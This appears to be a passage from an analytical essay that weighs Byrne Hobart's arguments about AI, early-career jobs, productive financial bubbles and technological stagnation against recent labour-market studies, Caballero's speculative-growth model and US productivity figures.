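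The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which demand for freelancers with substitutable skills, such as writing and translation, fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24 percent. This is closer to Hobart's picture, although the programmers who gained work are presumably not the translators who lost it.

### Workers aged 22 to 25

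*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford study, provides the best-known evidence on career stage. It uses ADP payroll records covering millions of US workers. An August 2026 update, with data through June, found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

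The 19 percent is a relative decline. Since November 2022, employment of young workers had fallen by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Almost half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the revision, reports that young workers' employment fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Where people use it more as a complement, employment was flat or rising, particularly for experienced workers. Young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, such as that found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced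 workers gained in those that depend on tacit knowledge.

Hobart's 2023 forecast has been half right. He named tacit knowledge as the advantage of experienced workers, and those workers gained. His idea that AI might favor the old over the young has also held up fairly well. But his prediction about beginners and the suggestion that AI would replace senior staff first both look wrong so far.

Some evidence on how beginners perform once hired supports Hobart's optimism about them. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a customer-support study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of novices much more than that of experienced staff. But higher productivity can also reduce the number of novices a company needs. If a tool lets each novice handle 30 percent more calls and the number of calls stays the same, the company needs about 23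 percent fewer novices.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to know how much of the 19 percent is due to AI. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It shrinks when they account for education, so something other than AI may be hurting young graduates. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was widespread, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

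Other studies disagree about the cause or even the pattern. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that AI adoption wasn't the main driver of falling early-career employment there. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 US occupations using data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. They found no effect on employment but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations. The lowest earners were hit hardest, while the highest earners saw no decline. The Stanford researchers found almost the reverse, an effect on jobs but little on base pay. Job losses confined to people under 26 could easily be hidden in an occupation's total employment, but that doesn't explain why the findings on pay differ.

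### The missing office jobs

Slower hiring also shows up in total white-collar employment. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) reported an estimate by labor-market researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and by RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall consists mostly of people who were never hired, and the two organizations treat AI as only a possible cause.

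Any such number depends heavily on the assumed trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, compared employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services with the level it would have reached by growing 1.9 percent a year, the rate from 2015 to 2019. He found a shortfall of about 3 million jobs, or 8 percent, which implies roughly 34.5 million actual jobs. The table shows how the shortfall would change with a lower normal growth rate over seven years.

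| Assumed growth per year | Jobs expected in 2026 | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 37.5 million | 3.0 million |
| 1.4% | 36.2 million | 1.7 million |
| 1.0% | 35.2 million | 0.7 million |

The timing also makes the decline harder to explain by AI alone. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before most employers could have reorganized around it. In *1 big thing* (2026), the Burning Glass Institute lists the correction of pandemic-era overhiring and the streamlining of operations alongside automation. The missing jobs are therefore consistent with the rival view but don't confirm it, and they don't support Hobart either.

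They do count against the layoff spiral in its original form. In CitriniResearch's scenario, consumers stop spending because they lose $180,000 salaries. A graduate who never gets a first job is badly off but has no such salary to lose, so the economy loses much less spending.

### Junior bankers and the supply of experience

Hobart's readers have most at stake in finance. His 2025 essay asks what junior investment bankers will do when a cheap tool can turn a company's annual report into a financial model, and the model into a presentation urging the company to sell more shares. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* warns against treating the Stanford result as a forecast for investment banking or accounting. Banks could get the same work from smaller junior teams, or keep the teams and ask them for more and deeper analysis, and the review leaves the net effect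 on jobs open. Hampole and colleagues estimated that, before generative AI, AI had reduced the employment share of the worst-affected business, financial and engineering occupations by 2 to 2.5 percent over five years. This loss is small and isn't specific to banks or junior staff.

Competition might protect some of these jobs for a while. If one bank uses AI to prepare twice as many pitches, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, and all of them may keep their analysts busy without closing many more deals. Hobart's tenfold increase in output would then preserve jobs but do little for clients.

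Cutting junior jobs also reduces the later supply of senior workers, because seniors start out as juniors. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models an economy in which people acquire tacit skills at work, and finds that competing firms automate more early-career tasks than is good for society. A single bank, for example, might not care about this, because it pays to train an analyst who can then take the skills to a competitor.

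Hobart is less attached to the traditional apprenticeship. He thinks the years between a person's mental peak and when they know enough to use it are partly wasted, and he hopes that questioning an LLM can shorten them. That should work best in occupations where the knowledge is already in text. But in the Stanford data, young workers are losing ground in those occupations, and the experienced workers who are gaining have the kind of knowledge that an LLM is least able to teach.

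## Whether AI can end technological stagnation

Better-paid analysts and faster programmers would not by themselves end the stagnation that Hobart and Huber describe in *Boom*, which is mostly outside computing. *The Benefits of Bubbles*, Ben Thompson's Stratechery essay, quotes the book at length. Hobart and Huber ask whether a child born today will see as much change as one born a century ago, when cars, telephones and electrical appliances were new. They write that futurists once predicted abundant nuclear energy and colonies across the solar system, but now discuss how soon civilization will collapse.

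Hobart told City Journal that in the middle of the 20th century, US output grew by about 2 percent a year beyond what extra hours and equipment could explain, and that this rate has roughly halved since about 1970. At 2 percent a year, the same labor and equipment would produce 2.7 times as much after 50 years, compared with 1.6 times at 1 percent.

His default explanation is that several very useful general-purpose technologies became practical in the late 19th century, spread during the 20th and then ran out. He also sees some merit in the view that regulation slowed progress, and he points out that a country can send its brightest farm children to Princeton for the first time only once. The book puts more weight on a growing aversion to risk. AI could help with a shortage of general-purpose technologies simply by being a new one, but if people have become too cautious to build things,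 it may mostly improve plans that they still won't carry out.

In *Book review*, Bayesian Investor is unimpressed by this part of the book, despite already believing in the stagnation, and thinks a reader who first met the idea there would probably still be puzzled by it. That seems fair, because the halving of productivity growth is evidence of a slowdown but doesn't show that risk aversion caused it.

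### Why everyone has to build at once

Hobart and Huber's remedy starts from the problem that some technologies are only worth developing if others are developed at the same time. Hobart explained this with the Apollo program in Lux Capital's *Why financial booms and busts are the key to our progress*. In 1955, one engineer could have sketched a spacesuit and another a craft for leaving the moon, but neither would have had a market unless somebody built the other. Once President Kennedy set a deadline, each specialist had a reason to start because all the others were starting too.

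Financial bubbles can do the same without a president. Hobart's example is the steady improvement of personal computers over many years. Software companies wrote programs too demanding for current machines, while chip companies designed processors more powerful than current programs needed. This was sensible as long as Microsoft and Intel trusted each other to deliver on time. Similarly, the first gas station in a town helped sell cars, and cheaper cars made it worth opening more gas stations.

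A made-up example shows how much confidence this takes. Suppose a chip factory costs $10 billion and will earn $15 billion if the AI companies expand as planned, but only $2 billion if they don't. If *p* is the probability that they expand, the factory is worth building when:

15p + 2(1 − p) > 10, or p > 8/13 ≈ 0.62

Suppose the $15 billion investment depends on four separate groups going ahead: power companies, AI labs, software firms and their customers. If each decides independently, the chipmaker needs to believe that each is about 89 percent likely to go ahead (the fourth root of 0.62). At 80 percent each, all four would go ahead only 41 percent of the time, which is too low. Soaring share prices help because everyone can see them and expects everyone else to respond. But the arrangement is fragile, because one group backing out can ruin the investment for the others.

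Bubbles also fund parallel experiments. The Manhattan Project simultaneously tried several ways of processing uranium and plutonium, and some failed. Hobart told City Journal that a smaller budget might have forced the project to pick a single method, and the wrong choice would have produced a "Manhattan boondoggle". He admits that luck played a part, since the bomb had to be physically possible.

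Hobart and Huber argue that only some bubbles do any good. In an *inflection* bubble, investors bet that the future will be very different from the past. Amazon's early shareholders, for instance, were betting on a store with unlimited shelf space, not just a slightly better bookstore. In a *mean-reversion* bubble, investors expect the present to continue and borrow against small, familiar returns, as they did with subprime mortgages in the 2000s. When this kind of bubble bursts, it does a lot of damage and leaves behind little that is new.

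This distinction is useful, but it is easier to apply after a boom than during one. The same boom can contain both kinds of bet, such as a laboratory trying to build a new kind of intelligence and a lender assuming that this year's chip rental prices will continue.

### Hobart on the AI boom

On 19 November 2025, Hobart discussed AI on the live technology show TBPN, where he introduced himself as a partner at Anomaly. The hosts had just read out his essay for The Economist, *How I learned to love financial bubbles*. He agreed that AI was in a bubble and called this "pretty good". If TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, doesn't believe in AI, it won't build enough factories, Nvidia won't ship enough chips and the next models will be worse. Each company in the chain can take high prices as a sign that now is the time to build.

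The hosts raised Thompson's main worry with Hobart, which is that railroads and fiber-optic cables outlasted the investors who paid for them, but most big cloud companies write off AI chips over about five years. Hobart replied that a working chip usually loses its value because a newer one does more with the same electricity, so if a crash slows the arrival of newer chips, the old ones stay useful for longer. Power plants take years to build, and makers of gas turbines can make customers pay for orders they regret, so electricity might get cheaper just as the chips stopped losing value. AI at the level of the models available at the time would then be cheap and abundant.

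That is some consolation, though it would be odd to call it the end of stagnation. Hobart fears a more serious outcome, in which companies, regulators and investors together decide that AI is too dangerous to pursue. After the dot-com crash, Mark Zuckerberg could still start a social network from a dorm room, because that took only a laptop and very little money. AI needs so much capital that, in Hobart's words, "progress actually stops" if investors decide it is uninvestable.

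So AI is the sort of technology that most needs a bubble, and it would also suffer most when the bubble ended. Hobart was less worried about debt, because he thinks technology executives know their history and fear becoming irrelevant. This argument is the least convincing part of the interview, since knowing about earlier crashes hasn't reliably prevented later ones.

Even if the AI boom succeeds, its investors may not collect most of the gains. Hobart told City Journal that the true beneficiaries of electrification were manufacturers that used electricity, while electric utilities did poorly as growth stocks in the 1930s. On TBPN he imagined a trader from 1925 who arrives in 2025 wanting to buy every electricity stock, and finds that this would now mean buying every company. The share prices of AI companies are therefore a poor measure of AI's effect on the economy.

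### Is it still a bubble?

The Bayesian Investor review calls the claim that bubbles are good "somewhat true", partly because the authors have redefined the word to make it so. Their definition covers financial manias, the Apollo and Manhattan projects, and "filter bubbles" ranging from QAnon to the vaccine maker Moderna. All of these share a definite vision that attracts unusual commitment.

The objection is strong because the best examples are the least like a stock-market bubble. In Apollo, the government would pay for the spacesuit whether or not anyone else wanted one, while a company building AI data centers relies on other companies' forecasts. Apollo shows that a committed government can coordinate a project, but the book needs separate evidence for its reasons to expect the same of overexcited investors.

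The reviewer also says it is mostly false that Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, was a self-fulfilling prophecy. The alternative explanation is Wright's Law, under which costs fall as manufacturers gain experience from making more units. Wright's Law weakens the argument about shared belief, but there is still a case for a boom because booms also make companies produce more units.

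### When optimism pays for itself

The MIT economist Ricardo Caballero offers a better test of the idea in *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), where he asks when high share prices can produce the investment that justifies them. He cites an estimate that US spending on AI infrastructure could average 2.8 percent of GDP a year from 2026 to 2032, compared with 2.4 percent for the railroads and 0.8 percent for telecom networks.

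In his model:

output = A × K^α × N^(1−α), with N = 1 + γM

*K* is ordinary equipment and *N* is effective labor, in which the human workforce counts as 1. *M* is the amount of AI capital, and *γ* is the labor each unit supplies. *A* is the general level of technology, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of equipment.

Usually each extra machine earns less than the last, because there are only so many workers to use it. But AI capital adds to the supply of labor, so investors can expand capital and labor together, and the return stays level until AI reaches a limit such as a shortage of data or computing power. Income also moves from workers, who in the model spend everything they earn, to owners of capital, who save a larger share as they get richer. The extra saving lowers the return that investors require, so each round of investment makes later rounds easier to fund.

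The economy can end up with either a lot of capital or a little if the return on AI capital is below the cost of funding it when deployment begins, but above that cost by the time deployment is complete. The numbers here are invented and simplify the model:

| Case | Return on AI capital | Funding cost at start | Funding cost at full deployment | Where the economy can settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
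| Baseline | 12% | 14% | 10% | High or low capital |
| Costlier borrowing | 12% | 17% | 13% | Low capital only |
| More productive AI | 16% | 14% | 10% | High capital only |

In the baseline case, the outcome depends on investors' confidence. Optimistic investors bid up the value of capital above what it costs to build, companies build more, and funding eventually becomes cheap enough to support the original prices. This works only if expanding is neither too easy nor too hard. If investors lose confidence halfway, prices drop, companies stop replacing what wears out, and the economy slides back to where it began, even if the technology hasn't changed.

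Large government deficits, higher borrowing costs for AI companies and faster chip obsolescence all push the economy toward the second row, where optimism will not help. Obsolescence complicates Hobart's argument because, although a slower boom may prolong the life of old chips, as he says, rapid progress in chips makes the boom harder to sustain.

Caballero calls this a possibility argument and doesn't claim that current prices fit it. The argument supports Hobart on bubbles, but its mechanism depends on AI doing workers' jobs and shrinking their share of income, which is the rival to Hobart's view of work. The model also holds *A* constant, so a successful boom raises output to a higher level, where it stops growing. To end stagnation in Hobart's sense, the boom would also have to speed up the discovery of new technology, which the model doesn't include.

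Falling share prices are thus a danger to the boom but weak evidence about the technology. On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq 100 index fell 4.5 percent, according to the closing prices shown with 24/7 Wall St.'s *Productivity Beat and Falling Labor Costs Keep Fed Cut Odds Alive* (2026). That morning, official figures had put US productivity growth well above forecasts. Investors were revising what they would pay for some companies, but they hadn't learned that AI doesn't work. Low share prices can still make it harder for companies to raise money and hire. Hobart told TBPN that when Meta's share price collapsed in 2022, Zuckerberg was in no danger of losing control, yet the company found recruiting harder.

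A fall in share prices doesn't prove that the boom is over, either. In the Economist essay, Hobart noted that the Nasdaq 100 at its 2002 low was still 40 percent higher than in 1995, when newspapers were calling internet shares crazy.

### What the productivity figures show

Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist whose payroll study found a growing gap for young workers, thinks AI's productivity gains have started to appear. Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* quotes his estimate in the Financial Times that US productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent annual average of the past decade. His estimate reflects a revision that removed about 403,000 jobs from the year's count, while GDP growth stayed strong, including a 3.7 percent rate in the fourth quarter.

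Official estimates of US labor productivity growth are more modest. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* gives a preliminary figure of 2.2 percent for 2025, and Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions* reports a revision to 2.1 percent. The revision lowered fourth-quarter growth from an annual rate of 2.8 percent to 1.8 percent, with business output up only 1.5 percent.

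| Period | Growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2024, official | 3.0% |
| 2025, Brynjolfsson's estimate | 2.7% |
| 2025, official, revised | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026, official | 2.1% |

The last row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Single quarters are much noisier. Quartz (2026) reported productivity growth at an annual rate of 0.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the latest rate in its title. Someone could therefore pick a quarter to support either the claim that AI has transformed the economy or the claim that it has had no effect.

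Brynjolfsson was right that productivity is growing faster than it did in the previous decade, but it is much harder to credit AI for this. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and calculates that growth averaged 2.7 percent a year from then until the third quarter of 2025. Like the peak in office jobs, the acceleration came too soon after ChatGPT's release for AI to explain much of it. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put average growth over the current business cycle, which began before the pandemic, at 2.2 percent. The past year's 2.1 percent is about average for the cycle, even though far more people now use AI and the models are far better.

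Output per hour is also the wrong measure for testing *Boom*, because it can rise when companies buy more equipment, and the slowdown Hobart described to City Journal was in productivity excluding that effect. AI companies have been buying unusually large amounts of equipment. Even in 2024, Hobart was "very cautious" about extrapolating the promising recent numbers. The Diff published his *Productivity Paradoxes* on 19 May 2026, but the essay is paywalled, so his public position on the newer figures is unknown.

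It is reasonable to expect a delay because companies need time to reorganize around AI. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 parts in 1,000 hours. It adopts AI and spends 100 of those hours reorganizing, so output falls to 900 parts and measured productivity falls by 10 percent. Two years later, the same 1,000 hours yield 1,200 parts. The statistics include the hours spent reorganizing but leave out the improved organization that resulted. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve. Caballero cites work by Kristina McElheran, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues that found this pattern among industrial companies adopting AI.

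The notes to *E56* (2024), an episode of Turpentine's The Riff, describe a different J-curve, in which AI first lowers prices by cutting costs and may later raise them as AI companies charge more and use more energy. Either curve could occur without the other. It is unclear from the notes whether Hobart or Torenberg proposed the price curve.

Hobart told TBPN that there is a more practical reason for delay: big companies are reluctant to use AI to multiply their output until they have worked out who to blame for its mistakes. When a person does the job, someone can be held responsible. He expects small companies to adopt AI-based products first and grow faster, and the suppliers of those products to sell to larger companies later, much as the payments company Stripe did.

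These explanations are plausible, but people can also use them to excuse disappointing figures indefinitely. They are more useful with a date by which productivity growth should improve. If growth, adjusted for the new equipment, is no better several years after large companies have reorganized around AI, the J-curve will be a weak explanation.

### Faster research and slower testing

AI's best chance of ending stagnation is to make discovery itself faster. Caballero cites a 2026 paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who argue that "weak links" can restrain growth even when machines do many of the tasks. A simple formula shows why:

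overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here *s* is the share of a project's time that AI can shorten, and *k* is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a new battery takes 100 weeks to develop, with 40 weeks of reading, design and analysis and 60 weeks of building and testing. If AI does the reading, design and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 64 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.6. If AI does them instantly, the project still takes 60 weeks. The maximum speed-up is much higher in mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof, than in medicine, where researchers have to wait to see how patients respond.

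*Boom* is relevant here because a boom can pay for ten laboratories to test ten batteries at once, which produces ten results in the time of one. This won't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. But where researchers have more good ideas than test benches, a surge of reckless investment might be more useful than a smarter model.

Hobart expects AI to advance fastest in software, where a model works entirely with code, and more slowly in physical settings, where accidents such as someone tripping over a cable can interfere. He thinks people will gradually rearrange more of the economy to suit AI. He gave the example of Facebook, which spent years reaching people in poorer countries through internet cafés until smartphones arrived.

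Some of the changes AI is causing are already physical. Thompson points out that growth in US generating capacity has stagnated for two decades, and that AI companies now give investors a powerful reason to build more. He hopes cheap electricity would make possible inventions that nobody has bothered to attempt. That benefit doesn't depend on the models continuing to improve or on investors getting their money back. For example, the internet still runs on cables laid in the 1990s by companies that built too much fiber and went bankrupt.
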